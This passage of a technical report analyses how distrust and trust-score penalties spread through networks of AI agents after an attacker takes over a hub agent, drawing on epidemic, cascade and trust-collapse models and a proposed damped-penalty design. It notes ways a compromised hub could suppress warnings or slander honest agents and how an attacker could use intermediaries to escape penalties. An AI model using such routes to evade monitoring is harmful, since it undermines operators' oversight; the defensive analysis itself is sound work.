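- **Pass it repeatedly:** B = T − D, and the result is Cᵏ.

With one-step distrust, a chain can contain any number of trust links but only one distrust link, at the end. If D discovers that H is compromised, A should distrust H too, because A trusts D. The chain ends there, so H's opinions of other agents no longer matter to A. But the warning may not spread beyond A. Only A trusts D directly, and every chain of trust from B, C, E or F to D passes through H. If agents have to forward warnings themselves, H can suppress this one.

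With repeated distrust, the chain continues past the distrusted agent. Suppose F distrusts H, which had endorsed A and criticised C. With trust as 1 and distrust as −1, F's view of A is −1 × 1 = −1, so F distrusts A. F's view of C is −1 × −1 = 1, so F trusts C. Transpose trust also carries F's distrust back to the agents that trust H.

### Why distrust does not chain as trust does

If F trusts A and A trusts D, F has some reason to trust D. But if F distrusts H and H distrusts C, it is unclear what F should think of C. Guha and colleagues give two plausible answers. F may believe that H's values are the opposite of its own, in which case F can probably trust C. Or F may consider H a poor judge, and an agent that even a poor judge looks down on may be worse still. If H has been taken over, its opinion of C may also have become meaningless.

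Multiplying the numbers assumes the first answer, and it can produce absurd results. Suppose A discovers the compromise and distrusts H, but H still endorses A. Multiplying around this loop gives −1 × 1 = −1, so A distrusts itself. Over many steps, multiplication can also override an agent's directly stated opinions.

The researchers show how to represent the second answer by replacing each nonzero entry m with eᵐ. Two links of distrust then give e⁻¹ × e⁻¹ = e⁻², or 0.14, which is lower than the 0.37 for a single link, so distrust adds up along the chain instead of cancelling out. They report no error rates for this version, so the poor results below for repeated distrust apply only to multiplying the original entries.

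### The Epinions test

The Epinions data contained 131,829 users and 841,372 judgements, of which 85% were trust and 15% distrust. Guha and colleagues tested 81 versions of the method on 3,250 judgements, hiding one judgement at a time and predicting it from the rest. Always guessing "trust" would have been wrong 15% of the time, so they also reported errors on a balanced set of 498 trust and 498 distrust judgements, where that guess would be wrong half the time.

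These are the error rates after 20 steps. This version turned each score into a yes or no based on whether the user trusted or distrusted people with similar scores.

| Treatment of distrust | Direct propagation only: all judgements | Direct propagation only: balanced set | All four ways: all judgements | All four ways: balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 7.7% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 18.0% |
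| Passed one step | 6.7% | 16.2% | 6.4% | 14.7% |
| Passed repeatedly | 8.4% | 20.6% | 7.9% | 18.0% |

The best version overall combined one-step distrust with all four ways of propagating trust. On the balanced set of 996 cases, it made about 33 fewer mistakes than the version that ignored distrust. Repeated distrust was wrong 36.5% of the time when it used only direct propagation and a cruder way of turning scores into answers, a single cut-off for all users. That is more than twice the error rate of always guessing "trust". One-step distrust was wrong 11.9% of the time under the same conditions.

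Repeated distrust was sometimes more accurate than one-step distrust. Some versions added up the results for chains of every length and gave longer chains less weight. When each extra step halved the weight and all four ways were in use, repeated distrust had an error rate of 7.4%, compared with 9.2% for one-step distrust. Passing distrust further is therefore less harmful if it weakens quickly with each step.

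The test also measured whether the method could predict whom users distrusted, not whether those people deserved it. If users distrusted someone because of that person's associates, a method that reproduced this prejudice would score well. The results support one-step distrust as a description of how people judged each other on Epinions, but they are weaker evidence that it would identify compromised agents.

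### Lowering trust on a peer's report

Bergstra and Burgess (2014), in *Promises, Impositions, and other Directionals*, describe a simpler rule in which an agent asks one peer for its opinion. Trust has five levels, from −2 (strong distrust) to 2 (strong trust). An agent with a neutral view of another, 0, asks a peer before deciding whether to use a program that the other recommends:

| Peer's trust in the other agent | What the peer does | Asking agent's new trust |
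|---|---|---|
| −2 | Reports it | −1 |
| −1 or 0 | Probably declines to answer | 0 |
| 1 | Reports it | 0 |
| 2 | Reports it | 1 |

Distrust weakens by one level when it is reported and then stops spreading, because an agent at −1 does not normally pass its opinion on. This rule also limits distrust to one step, but without matrices. Distrust at −1 also has a mild effect on behaviour. In the paper's example, an agent at −1 will not start using a program recommended by the distrusted agent, but it keeps using one it has already used for the same task. It removes the program only at −2.

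This caution limits the damage from slander but makes the rule a poor way to warn agents about a compromised hub. Only agents with a neutral opinion ask for advice, so the agents in the greatest danger, those that trust the hub, never receive the warning. The rule also ignores how much the asking agent trusts its peer, so a compromised hub could turn every neutral agent that asked it against an honest agent. Weighting each report by trust in the peer would help against unknown slanderers, but it would make a trusted hub's slander more effective.

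### Whether language-model agents generalise distrust

All of these rules specify how a program should adjust trust, but a language-model agent may respond differently when it learns that another agent's associate is compromised. It could ignore the connection or distrust everyone the compromised agent ever dealt with. Non-exhaustive searches found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that tested this.

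Two recent papers study related questions. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) covers how trust between agents forms, breaks and recovers. *The Memory Curse* (2026) examines what it calls the contagion of distrust in a game where three agents could contribute to a common good. The researchers replaced short-memory agents with long-memory ones, and the remaining short-memory agent kept trying to cooperate even when both other agents had long memories. Agents in this game reacted to what the other players had done, so the results do not show whether they would distrust another agent because of its associates.

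A direct test could give agents a choice between four partners with identical work records. One would have been endorsed by a compromised agent, one would have endorsed that agent, one would have received bad ratings from it, and one would have no connection with it. Researchers could vary whether each connection dated from before or after the takeover. If agents avoided partners whose connections all dated from before the takeover, they would be penalising them without good reason. Agents might still refuse to work with these partners even after an operator cancelled the compromised agent's endorsements and corrected the scores.

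## When a local loss of trust becomes a general collapse

Distrust of a compromised hub can stop at its direct contacts, or it can spread until agents that never dealt with the hub stop relying on one another. Researchers have modeled similar turning points in epidemics, fashions and financial crises. More links make a network safer in some models but not in others, mainly because the models are built on different assumptions about what makes an agent lose trust.

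### Distrust that spreads like an infection

In the simplest model, distrust passes along each link separately, as a disease does. An agent that has lost trust affects each of its contacts at a certain rate (the passing rate) and regains its own trust at another (the clearing rate). It can then lose trust again. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) gives the standard condition for the spread to die out:

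passing rate / clearing rate < 1/λ

The epidemic threshold is 1/λ. If the ratio is above this threshold, the spread can continue and extend across the network. λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's matrix, a table with a row and a column for each agent, with a 1 where two agents are linked and a 0 where they are not. Roughly, λ is the factor by which the number of possible routes through the network grows with each extra hop, counting routes that double back.

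In a ring, every agent has two contacts, so the number of routes doubles with each hop. This makes λ 2 and the threshold 0.5. In a star, a hub has 100 contacts with no other links, so there are 100 ways out of the hub but only one way back from each contact. Routes multiply by 100 every two hops, or by 10 per hop, which makes λ 10 and the threshold 0.1. With 101 agents each, the ring has 101 links and the star has 100, but the star's threshold is one-fifth of the ring's. If distrust passes along a link at a rate of 0.1 an hour and clears at 0.5 an hour, the ratio is 0.2. This is below the ring's threshold but above the star's, so distrust dies out in the ring but can persist in the star.

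λ can never exceed the largest number of contacts that any agent has, as *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) explains, so a network without well-connected agents cannot have a very low threshold. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) found that in a wide range of spreading models, the shape of the network affects the threshold only through λ. An operator can therefore compare two designs by calculating one number for each. In the seven-agent example, if distrust can pass either way along any link of trust or endorsement, λ is 2.86 and the threshold is 0.35. Without H, only the links between A and D and between B and E remain. λ falls to 1 and the threshold rises to 1.

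For a loss of trust to persist, agents must be able to lose trust more than once. In the star network, the hub regains trust and then loses it again because of the contacts it affected earlier. In *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié study computers that cannot catch the same virus again after a repair. Agents that investigate an accusation once and ignore repetitions would behave similarly. The researchers prove that, below the threshold, an infection that starts in a few computers reaches only a small share of a large network.

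The spread can stay small even above the threshold. Suppose agents form a long ring, and each one that loses trust has one chance to spread distrust to each neighbour, with probability 0.6. This is above the threshold of 0.5, yet distrust reaches only four agents on average, including the first, because it has only one path in each direction and a single failure to spread stops it on that path.

How far distrust spreads also depends on where it starts. Suppose it has a 5% chance of crossing each link. If it starts at a hub with 100 contacts, it affects 6 agents on average, including the one where it starts. If it starts at one of the contacts, the average is 1.3, because it usually doesn't reach the hub.

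### Whether a hub can reach everyone

These calculations assume that a hub affects each contact as easily as a less connected agent would. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, adapt the epidemic model to false claims among agents that can also correct them, and show that this assumption is crucial. If every agent has k contacts, a claim begins to multiply when

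q × τ × k > 1

Here q is the chance that an agent adopts a claim it receives, and τ is the amount of exposure each link carries before the sender corrects itself. Extra links raise the risk because each one adds exposure. But if each sender divides a fixed amount of exposure, b, among its contacts, the condition for a general collapse becomes q × b > 1, whatever the shape of the network. A hub with 100 contacts is therefore much less dangerous if it can send no more messages in total than any other agent. In simulations with b fixed, the chance of a large outbreak still varied somewhat with the network's shape, from 16% to 28% at the highest value of q.

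Niu and colleagues also tested six Grok 4.3 agents on 36 invented problems, planting a false answer in one agent each time. The number of direct contacts that accepted it averaged 0.67 when agents had two contacts, 1.33 when they had four and 1.67 when they had five, which is one third of the exposed contacts in every case. The test's design nearly guaranteed this result, because the false report had a stated reliability of 80% and two of the six agents had a less reliable source of their own. The agents followed the stated reliabilities exactly. The experiment confirms that more links expose more agents, but it doesn't measure how easily an agent would believe a real accusation.

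Removing links also makes it harder for agents to check one another's answers. In an example with 32 agents, each right 65% of the time, an agent needs at least 16 contacts for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time. With 16 contacts and 0.12 units of exposure per link, a false claim dies out only if agents adopt it less than 52% of the time. If they adopt it two thirds of the time, any network with enough links for 90% accuracy has too many for the claim to die out. The calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent. Agents that share a language model often make the same mistakes, so extra contacts would probably improve accuracy less than calculated.

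### Distrust that needs several contacts

A single warning may not be enough to make an agent lose trust. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002), each agent observes its contacts and permanently changes state once a certain share of them, φ, has changed. Watts had fashions, new technologies and failing power grids in mind, but the change could also represent an agent ceasing to trust the others in its network.

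A hub is hard to tip under this rule. If φ is 0.2, an agent with five contacts gives up as soon as one of them does, while an agent with 100 contacts holds out until 20 have. Watts calls an agent vulnerable if a single contact can tip it, which requires φ to be no more than 1/k, where k is its number of contacts. A small start can grow into a global cascade, one that takes in a sizeable share of even a very large network, if

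Σ k(k − 1)ρₖpₖ > m

- pₖ is the share of agents that have k contacts.
- ρₖ is the share of those agents that are vulnerable.
- m is the average number of contacts.
- Σ means adding up the results for every value of k.

The condition requires each agent that gives up to cause, on average, more than one other to give up. A random link leads to an agent with k contacts with probability kpₖ/m, since well-connected agents are at the end of more links. If that agent is vulnerable, it gives up and exposes its other k − 1 contacts. Summing over k gives the left side of the condition divided by m, which must exceed 1.

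Suppose every agent has four contacts and φ is 0.2. Every agent is then vulnerable, the left side is 4 × 3 = 12 and the right side is 4, so a global cascade is possible. If every agent has six contacts, one contact is only 17% of the total, so no agent is vulnerable and the left side is zero. The extra links make this network safer, whereas in the epidemic model they would make it more dangerous. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) notes the same contrast. But a cascade also needs links to spread, so having too few can prevent one. In a random network with a φ of 0.18, the condition holds when agents average between about 1 and 5.8 contacts.

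Near the upper limit, cascades are rare but very large. Watts ran 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 agents with an average of 6.14 contacts, starting each with a single agent. Only one trial produced a global cascade, which took over nearly the whole network, and its start looked no different from the others. A long history of small, contained incidents is therefore weak evidence that a network is safe. A network that doesn't meet the condition can also have a global cascade, because the condition is exact only for infinitely large networks. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) reports global cascades in finite networks well inside the range where the condition rules them out.

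### A hub as victim and as starting point

Hubs are difficult to tip but effective at tipping others. If S is the share of agents in the largest connected group of vulnerable ones, an agent with k contacts that gives up sets off a global cascade with probability

1 − (1 − S)ᵏ

When S is 1%, the probability is 5% for an agent with five contacts and 63% for one with 100. Watts's model also supports Pavlovic's point that networks with hubs withstand random shocks well but are vulnerable to targeted attacks.

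In the seven-agent example, suppose φ is 0.3. If F gives up, only one of H's six contacts has done so, and H stays. If C also gives up, the share rises to two of six, or 33%, and H gives up too. A, B, D and E then follow, since each has lost half of its contacts. If H is the first to give up, all six others follow at once.

Language-model agents do not seem to use a fixed proportion of contacts as their threshold. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) asked agents running on a small Mistral model whether to share a political post, and told them how many of their contacts had shared it. They ran each combination 200 times. Agents with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share the post once 28–34% of their contacts had (about 6 or 7), depending on the post. For agents with 152 contacts, the threshold was only 8–12% (about 12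 to 18). The agents with 152 contacts therefore needed more of them to have shared the post, but far fewer than Watts's rule would require.

Baumann and Starnini then ran the agents in networks of 1,000. In networks with hubs, between 5.6% and 14.7% of agents, chosen at random, had to share a post at the start for it to reach at least half the network. A prediction based on the agents' average response to the fraction of their contacts who had shared a post, ignoring how many contacts each agent had, wrongly showed posts spreading from a tiny starting group. Predictions based on the measured responses to both this fraction and the number of contacts matched the outcomes well. But an agent loses nothing by sharing a post, and these agents were told to maximise engagement. An agent that needs its partners to finish a job may be slower to stop relying on them.

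The source's reputation also matters. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) asked agents whether they accepted a plausible weather forecast that some of their ten peers had accepted. About three peers were enough to persuade an agent if the prompt described them as experts, but it took more than nine if the prompt described them as unreliable. Agents instructed to be highly sceptical never accepted the forecast. By analogy, a few reputable agents that turn against a partner could do as much damage as many unknown ones.

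In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) found that the share of agents needed to overturn a convention depended heavily on their positions in the network. They measured how four language models choose between two words when trying to match a partner, then used those responses to simulate 10,000 agents that had already settled on one word, and added committed agents that always used the other. In the network with the largest hubs, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention was 3% if they occupied the hubs, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they had the fewest contacts. The results varied widely between models and words, and some conventions held until at least 95% of agents were committed. Even at the 3% median, an attacker would have to control about 300 hubs, not just one.

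### Trust that depends on itself

A loss of trust can also feed on its own speed. During the 2008 financial crisis, banks abruptly stopped lending to each other, although workers and factories were as productive as before. To explain how this can happen, da Gama Batista, Bouchaud and Challet (2014), in *Sudden Trust Collapse in Networked Societies*, model a network in which trust affects links and links affect trust. An agent's trustworthiness in the eyes of others is

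h = h₀ + f·h\*·k·tanh(h̄/h\*) + d·min(0, δh)

- h₀ is the intrinsic term, which stands for the agent's own quality. In the simulations it starts as a random number between 0 and 2.
- The second part is the neighbour term. It depends on the agent's number of contacts, k, and their average trustworthiness, h̄. The strength of their influence is f. The function tanh runs from −1 to 1, so the term levels off at f·h\*·k in either direction, and h\* sets how soon.
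- The third part is the panic term. δh is the latest change in the agent's trustworthiness, and min(0, δh) ignores any rise. The panic factor, d, sets how strongly others react to a fall.

The simulations use an f of 1 and an h\* of 5. For an agent with ten contacts, the neighbour term can therefore range from −50 to 50, while the agent's own quality contributes at most about 2. Giving neighbours this much weight is a strong assumption, because an agent with a long record of checked work would probably be affected much less by its contacts.

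At each step, the model picks two agents at random. If they have no link, they form one with probability (r/N) × z/(1 + z). If they have a link, they break it with probability 1/(1 + z). In both cases,

z = e^(αg − β|hᵢ − hⱼ|)

N is the number of agents, and r is their general readiness to form links. g is the average trustworthiness of the network, and α sets how much it matters. The last term is the gap in trustworthiness between the two agents, and β sets how strongly agents prefer partners of similar trustworthiness.

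Links break much more easily than they form. With α = 1 and β = 0, the chance of a link breaking is 5% when g = 3, 50% when g = 0 and 95% when g = −3. With 200 agents and r = 1, the chance of a link forming is at most 0.5%, however much the agents trust each other.

### Two stable states

Da Gama Batista and colleagues simulated 200 agents for 100,000 steps, with 100 runs for each combination of β and the panic factor d. The network generally settled into either a state with many links and high trust or one with few links and low trust. Starting with no links and no panic, it reached the high-trust state if β was below about 1.5. Raising d lowered this limit. Crashes appeared once d reached about 2, and the high-trust state became unreachable as d approached 4.

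When the simulations started with 90% of all possible links already in place, trust survived at considerably higher values of β. Both the trusting state and the collapsed state are therefore stable over a wide range of settings, and which one a network is in depends on its history. Two networks with identical agents and rules can be in different states because one of them once had a crisis.

The panic factor determines what happens to an agent that loses its last contact, because the agent's neighbour term is then zero and only its intrinsic trustworthiness and the panic term remain. In the table, such an agent's intrinsic trustworthiness has just dropped from 6 to 1.

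| Steps after the loss | d = 0.5 | d = 3 | d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1.5 | −14 | −24 |
| 3 | −0.25 | −44 | −124 |
| 4 | 1 | −89 | −499 |
| 5 | 1 | −134 | −1,874 |
| 6 | 1 | −134 | −6,874 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | −24,999 |

If d is below 1, the agent recovers quickly. Between 1 and 4, each fall can cause a larger one, but the falls eventually slow down, the panic term disappears and the agent returns to its intrinsic level. Above 4, it never recovers. A real trust score has a minimum, so it cannot fall forever, but panic could push it to that minimum within a few steps even if the agent's work has not changed. Lowering scores slowly is one way to prevent this loop.

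Trust can collapse without an attack. In networks of fewer than about 100 agents, random changes in links were enough to switch the whole network between high and low trust. Trust built up slowly and steadily, then collapsed abruptly. The paper's example has 100 agents and a panic factor of 3.9, so it is an extreme case. In larger networks, the chance of such a switch falls exponentially with size. Many teams of AI agents have far fewer than 100 members, so an operator who sees a sudden collapse in one could waste time searching for a compromised agent that doesn't exist.

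The model is less informative about hubs. The neighbour term grows with the number of contacts, so it can fall furthest for a hub when its contacts lose trust. It can drop from 500 to −500 for an agent with 100 contacts, but only from 5 to −5 for an agent with one. However, agents in the model link at random, and a preference for similar partners tends to break links between agents of very different standing. The network therefore forms groups of similarly connected agents rather than a few lasting hubs, and the paper does not test what happens when an attacker takes over a hub.

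### Why trust may not return

Agents must be more trustworthy to rebuild a network than to keep one together. In another simulation, with both d and β at 2, da Gama Batista and colleagues gradually lowered the intrinsic trustworthiness of all agents and then raised it again. The network collapsed at about −1 on their scale but re-formed only at about 0. If agents' trustworthiness is normally −0.5 and the network is intact, a crisis that briefly pushes trustworthiness below −1 destroys the links, and a return to −0.5 doesn't restore them.

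This happens because an agent that has lost its contacts no longer gets any support from the neighbour term, and low general trust makes any new link likely to break. Replacing a compromised hub with a sound one would improve one agent's intrinsic term, but the other agents would still have no links. An operator would have to restore many of the lost links at about the same time, or temporarily create better conditions than the network had before the crisis.

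Language-model agents have shown similar behaviour with beliefs. Banerjee and Moghaddas placed 30 agents in a network and gradually added permanent believers in a weather forecast, then removed them. Once all the agents believed the forecast, they kept believing it after the last permanent believer was gone. The gap between what it took to establish a belief and what it took to keep it was widest for the least plausible forecasts. In a middle range, identical conditions led to widespread belief in some runs and very little in others.

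If an accusation works like one of these forecasts, agents could keep distrusting an innocent agent long after its accusers stop repeating the accusation. But the experiment used small language models and a claim the agents could not check. The researchers also removed the pressure to believe the forecast without giving the agents evidence against it. A clear correction from the operator might work much better than just an end to the accusations.

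### Measuring the conditions in an agent network

The models identify four conditions that an operator would want to know:

| | Epidemic model | Watts's model | Trust-collapse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How readily distrust passes | Passing rate along each link | Share of contacts needed, φ | Strength of neighbours' influence, f, and of general trust, α |
| How fast it clears | Clearing rate | It never clears | Panic ends when the fall stops, but links return slowly |
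| Effect of more links | Easier spread | Easier at first, then harder | More support while trust is high, more to lose when it falls |
| Reaction to the speed of a fall | None | None | Panic factor, d |

Connectivity is the easiest to measure, because message logs show which agents communicate and how often. λ can then be calculated in seconds. Given what Niu and colleagues found about message budgets, the matrix should contain the amount of communication on each link instead of just ones and zeros.

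The strength of influence is harder to measure, but researchers have begun to estimate it. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* fitted trust weights to agents' discussions. *Contagion Networks* (2026) measured how far three agents passed on their preferences in evaluating work, and calculated an eigenvalue of 1.39 when all three were linked. Influence should grow when this value is above 1. But the measured influence of one agent on another was only 0.14 to 0.30, which for three agents gives an eigenvalue of at most about 0.6. Much of the total must therefore come from something else, perhaps each agent's influence on itself. An operator could reach opposite conclusions about the network's safety depending on whether they used the 1.39 or the influence between agents alone.

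An operator can find φ by questioning agents directly, as Baumann and Starnini did, but about trust. The prompt could state that 3 of an agent's 20 contacts have stopped working with a partner and ask whether it wants to continue. Varying both numbers would show whether agents respond to single reports, as in the epidemic model, or to the share of their contacts that have stopped, as in Watts's model. The operator could then judge whether extra links are likely to help. The clearing rate is harder to measure because the operator must follow agents over time after real or staged incidents.

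No published experiment seems to have measured a panic factor in language-model agents. A simple test would offer an agent two partners with a trust score of 70, one that has been at 70 for weeks and one that was at 95 an hour ago. If agents avoid the second partner more often, they are reacting to the speed of the fall. Agents can react this way only if they see or remember earlier scores, so an operator could reduce panic by showing them only the current score. But this would also hide sudden falls, which may be the first visible sign of a takeover.

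## Limiting how far a penalty travels

When a system lowers trust scores automatically, its operator can set in advance how much of a penalty passes from one agent to the next and how many hops it may travel. Without such limits, one failure can stop much of a network. In a test in *Recursive Governance* (2026), one agent's failure in a group of 17 blocks six others, including some that depend on it only indirectly.

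In July 2026, Sharma and colleagues at Ericsson proposed a gentler rule for software tools that agents from several companies share. When a tool is faulty, the tools that depend on it are also trusted less, but the penalty shrinks with each further link in the chain of dependence. The same rule could apply to agents that depend on one another's work.

### How the design calculates a penalty

In the Ericsson design, each tool's record lists the other tools whose output it uses. Together, these lists form a dependency graph. If a tool's trust score falls by P₀ points, each tool that depends on it, directly or indirectly, loses

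P₀ × γ^h

- P₀ is the base penalty.
- h is the number of hops between the two tools, counted along the shortest chain of dependencies.
- γ is the damping factor, between 0 and 1. The default is 0.5, so the penalty halves at each hop.

The default hop limit is three. A tool three hops away loses 12.5% of P₀, and a tool four hops away loses nothing. The program works outwards from the faulty tool:

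1. Put the faulty tool in a queue and mark it as visited.
2. Take the next tool from the queue. If it is already at the hop limit, go on to the one after it.
3. Otherwise, find every unvisited tool that depends directly on this one. Subtract the penalty for its distance, stopping at zero, then mark it as visited and add it to the queue.
4. If a tool's new score is below the threshold for its current state, start its move to the next, stricter state.
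5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

Two rules keep the penalties from compounding. Each tool loses points only once per event, even if several chains connect it to the faulty tool. Only outside evidence of a fault can start a new round of penalties, so a tool that loses points through a chain doesn't start one.

The paper leaves the size of P₀ unclear. In its example, a tool loses 18 points, then 10, then 3, and the last loss triggers the penalties. A dependent tool then loses 9 points, half of the first loss. It would have lost 15.5 points if P₀ were the total loss, or 1.5 if P₀ were the last loss. An operator would have to settle this before choosing a damping factor.

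### The seven agents after the attack on H

Suppose the operator applies the design to the seven agents, and each endorsed agent builds on its endorser's work. Then A, B and C depend on H, D depends on A, and E depends on B. The operator sets P₀ at 40 after discovering that an attacker controls H.

| Agent | Hops from H | Points lost | New score | New score without damping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
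| H | 0 | 40 | 45 | 45 |
| A, B and C (each) | 1 | 20 | 65 | 45 |
| D and E (each) | 2 | 10 | 75 | 45 |
| F | no path | 0 | 85 | 85 |

The design monitors a tool more closely if its score falls below 70, and can stop it from making changes if the score stays below 50 through a waiting period. With damping, A, B and C are monitored more closely but keep working, while D, E and F carry on as before. Without damping, the scores of A to E all fall to 45, the same as the compromised hub's, and these tools could lose the ability to make changes.

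The damping factor doesn't separate contaminated agents from sound ones. A, B and C have the same starting score and the same distance from H, so they cross each threshold together. All three stay at 70 or above with a γ of 0.375 or less, and fall to 49 with a γ of 0.9. If only A acted on H's false claims, B and C are wrongly penalised at any γ.

Which links the graph records can matter as much as the value of γ. F avoids the penalty because the graph records endorsements, even though F may have acted on H's claims. If the graph instead recorded which agents rely on H's messages, all six would be one hop from H and would fall to 65.

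The ban on new rounds of penalties protects D and E. If A's loss of 20 points started another round, D would lose 10 more points and fall to 65. B's loss would have the same effect on E. *DebtRank* compares similar rules for losses among banks. In one version, each bank passes a shock on only once, immediately after receiving it. The resulting losses are a lower limit on those that occur if banks keep passing shocks on until they fail. By analogy, a single round of penalties may understate the damage if a compromised agent keeps sending out bad results. However, the Ericsson design can respond to new evidence of harm with a new event.

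However, the system can count one attack as several events. If the operator later finds that H's messages led A to cause harm, and records this as a second fault with a P₀ of 40, D loses another 20 points and falls to 55. D could only have received H's corruption through A, so the system has penalised D twice for the same risk.

### What the proofs guarantee

Sharma and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends, that one event cannot set off a wave of complete shutdowns, and that the order of simultaneous events does not affect the scores. Each result depends on particular parts of the design.

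The procedure ends because a network has a limited number of tools and the program visits each one at most once. Damping isn't needed for this and wouldn't be enough by itself, since repeated halving never reaches zero. The design also rejects any new dependency that would create a loop. That may suit software tools, but agents that consult each other often depend on each other, which creates loops. The procedure would still end in such a network because the program records which tools it has visited.

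The stability result concerns the lowest threshold, 20, below which the system can shut a tool out entirely. If every tool's score is more than P₀ above this threshold, a single event cannot push any dependent tool below it. With a P₀ of 40, scores must be above 60, so all seven agents meet the condition at their starting score of 85. At the default setting, the condition is stricter than necessary, because a dependent tool loses at most half of P₀.

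This result doesn't rule out milder demotions, such as closer monitoring of A, B and C. It also covers only one event at a time. If H triggered four such penalties before A could recover, A's score would fall from 85 to 5.

The order of simultaneous events doesn't affect an agent's score, because each event subtracts a fixed number of points. An agent that loses 5 points from one event and 40 from another ends 45 points lower, or at zero if it had fewer than 45. The theorem extends this to the agent's state, but the proof covers only the score. States change one step at a time, so the order could affect the state if an operator removed the waiting periods. An agent at 85 that lost 5 points and then 40 would move down one step, to monitoring. If it lost the 40 points first, it would move to monitoring at 45 and could then move to restriction at 40. The next routine check might remove the difference.

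### Why the total loss can grow with distance

Sharma and colleagues also give an upper limit on the total penalty from k simultaneous events:

k × P₀ × (1 − γ^(D+1)) / (1 − γ)

where D is the hop limit. For one event with the default settings and a P₀ of 40, the limit is 40 + 20 + 10 + 5 = 75. But in the seven-agent example, A, B and C lose 60 points together and D and E lose 20, which makes 80. Including H's own 40, the total is 120.

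The formula counts one tool at each distance, so it is correct for a single chain but not for a network that branches. The correct total for the dependent tools is

P₀ × (n₁γ + n₂γ² + n₃γ³)

where n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of tools one, two and three hops away. If each tool has b others that depend on it, and none of them overlap, the total loss is multiplied by b × γ at each hop. When b × γ is above 1, the loss per tool shrinks with distance but the total loss grows. The table uses a P₀ of 40 and a γ of 0.5.

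| Dependants per tool | Total lost at hop 1 | Total lost at hop 2 | Total lost at hop 3 | Tools penalised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 35 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 14 | 120 |
| 3 | 60 | 90 | 135 | 39 | 285 |

The tools in Ericsson's simulation had an average degree of 2.3, but the paper doesn't specify whether this counts only dependants or links in both directions. If it counts only dependants, b × γ is 1.15, so the total would grow until the penalties reached the hop limit or there were no new tools to penalise. If it counts links in both directions, each tool has 1.15 dependants on average, b × γ is 0.575, and the total would shrink.

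The hop limit therefore matters more in a branching network than the halving of penalties suggests. But it also misses any real contamination that travels further than the limit. Gyöngyi and colleagues illustrate a similar choice with seven web pages, four good and three bad. Trusting everything within one link of known good pages finds three of the good pages, and allowing two links finds all four. Allowing three also includes a bad page. The best limit depends on where the first misleading link is, which an operator usually doesn't know.

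An attacker could also exploit the limit. Each extra intermediary between a compromised agent and an accomplice halves the accomplice's penalty, and three intermediaries remove it. The limit may help little when a hub is compromised, because most of the agents it affects may be only one hop away. If H had 100 direct dependants, all of them would fall from 85 to 65, and the hop limit would protect none of them. An operator can apply the corrected formula to each agent before anything goes wrong to find which failures would put too many others under suspicion at once.

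### Dividing a penalty among agents

A system can keep the total penalty from growing by dividing an agent's penalty among its contacts. Gyöngyi and colleagues call this "splitting", and TrustRank uses it for trust. They note that a system can combine it with "dampening", which multiplies trust by the same factor at each link.

If the Ericsson design combined them, H would pass on 20 points in total, and A, B and C would lose 6.7 each. A would pass half of its loss to D, and B would pass half of its loss to E. A, B and C would then score 78.3, and D and E would score 81.7, so none would come under closer monitoring. Together the five would lose 26.7 points. In any network, the dependants within three hops could lose at most 35 points in total.

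The drawback is that an agent's penalty then depends on how many others share it. *Graph-based Anomaly Detection and Description* (2014) reports the same objection to splitting trust, which is that two equally trusted pages pass different amounts to each page they link to if one has more links. This could be dangerous with penalties. If H had 100 direct dependants, each would lose only 0.2 points, although a false message does not become weaker when H sends it to more agents.

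Splitting a penalty among several agents is easier to justify for blame than for contamination. *Spam and Popularity Ratings for Combating Link Spam* (Dalal, 2007) divides a spam page's penalty among the pages that link to it, though its tests covered only small examples. Agents that jointly endorsed a bad agent may each deserve only part of the blame, but false data may fully contaminate every agent that used it.

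The method of Wu and Konstantinidis, which penalises endorsers, divides in yet another way. The penalties are

π = γEs + γ²E²s + γ³E³s + …

- π lists the penalty for each endorser.
- s lists how badly each agent has behaved, from 0 to 1. It is 1 − e^(−βN), where N is the agent's total negative feedback and β sets how quickly the value rises.
- E is the table of endorsements, divided so that each endorser's add up to about 1.

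If γ is 0.5 and D misbehaves so badly that its value in s is 1, A's penalty is 0.5, because A endorses only D. H's penalty is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.083, because A is one of the three agents that H endorses. If H misbehaves instead, nobody receives a penalty, because no agent endorses H.

No endorser's penalty can exceed γ/(1 − γ), which is 1 at this γ. The total across the network has no such limit, since any number of agents can endorse the same offender. Wu and Konstantinidis stop the calculation either after a fixed number of hops or when another hop would change the penalties by less than a chosen amount. The second option adapts to the network but makes it harder to predict how far a penalty will travel.

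They also ran a simulation with seven agents, in which two endorsers had the same 60% chance of a good rating for their own work. One endorsed a well-behaved agent and the other endorsed a badly behaved one. Every agent started with a reputation of 0.8. After 30 rounds, the first endorser's reputation was about 0.87 and the second's was about 0.60. The gap reflects both the penalty for the bad endorsement and the reward for the good one. The researchers kept all endorsements fixed, so the second endorser could not limit its losses by withdrawing its support.

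### Faster warnings explain most of the benefit

Sharma and colleagues simulated three companies with 15 agents and 30 tools between them. Faults occurred at random, on average once every two hours, and each lowered a tool's score by 10 to 30 points. Agents called each tool twice a minute on average. The researchers ran the simulation 1,000 times, each covering 72 hours, and compared four arrangements:

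| Arrangement | Mean delay before a warning | Mean number of affected services |
|---|---|---|
| No trust system | 3 hours | 7.71 |
| Each company monitors its own tools | 33 minutes | 3.82 |
| The same, with direct warnings between companies | about 0.5 seconds | 3.24 |
| Ericsson design | 0.055 seconds | 3.01 |

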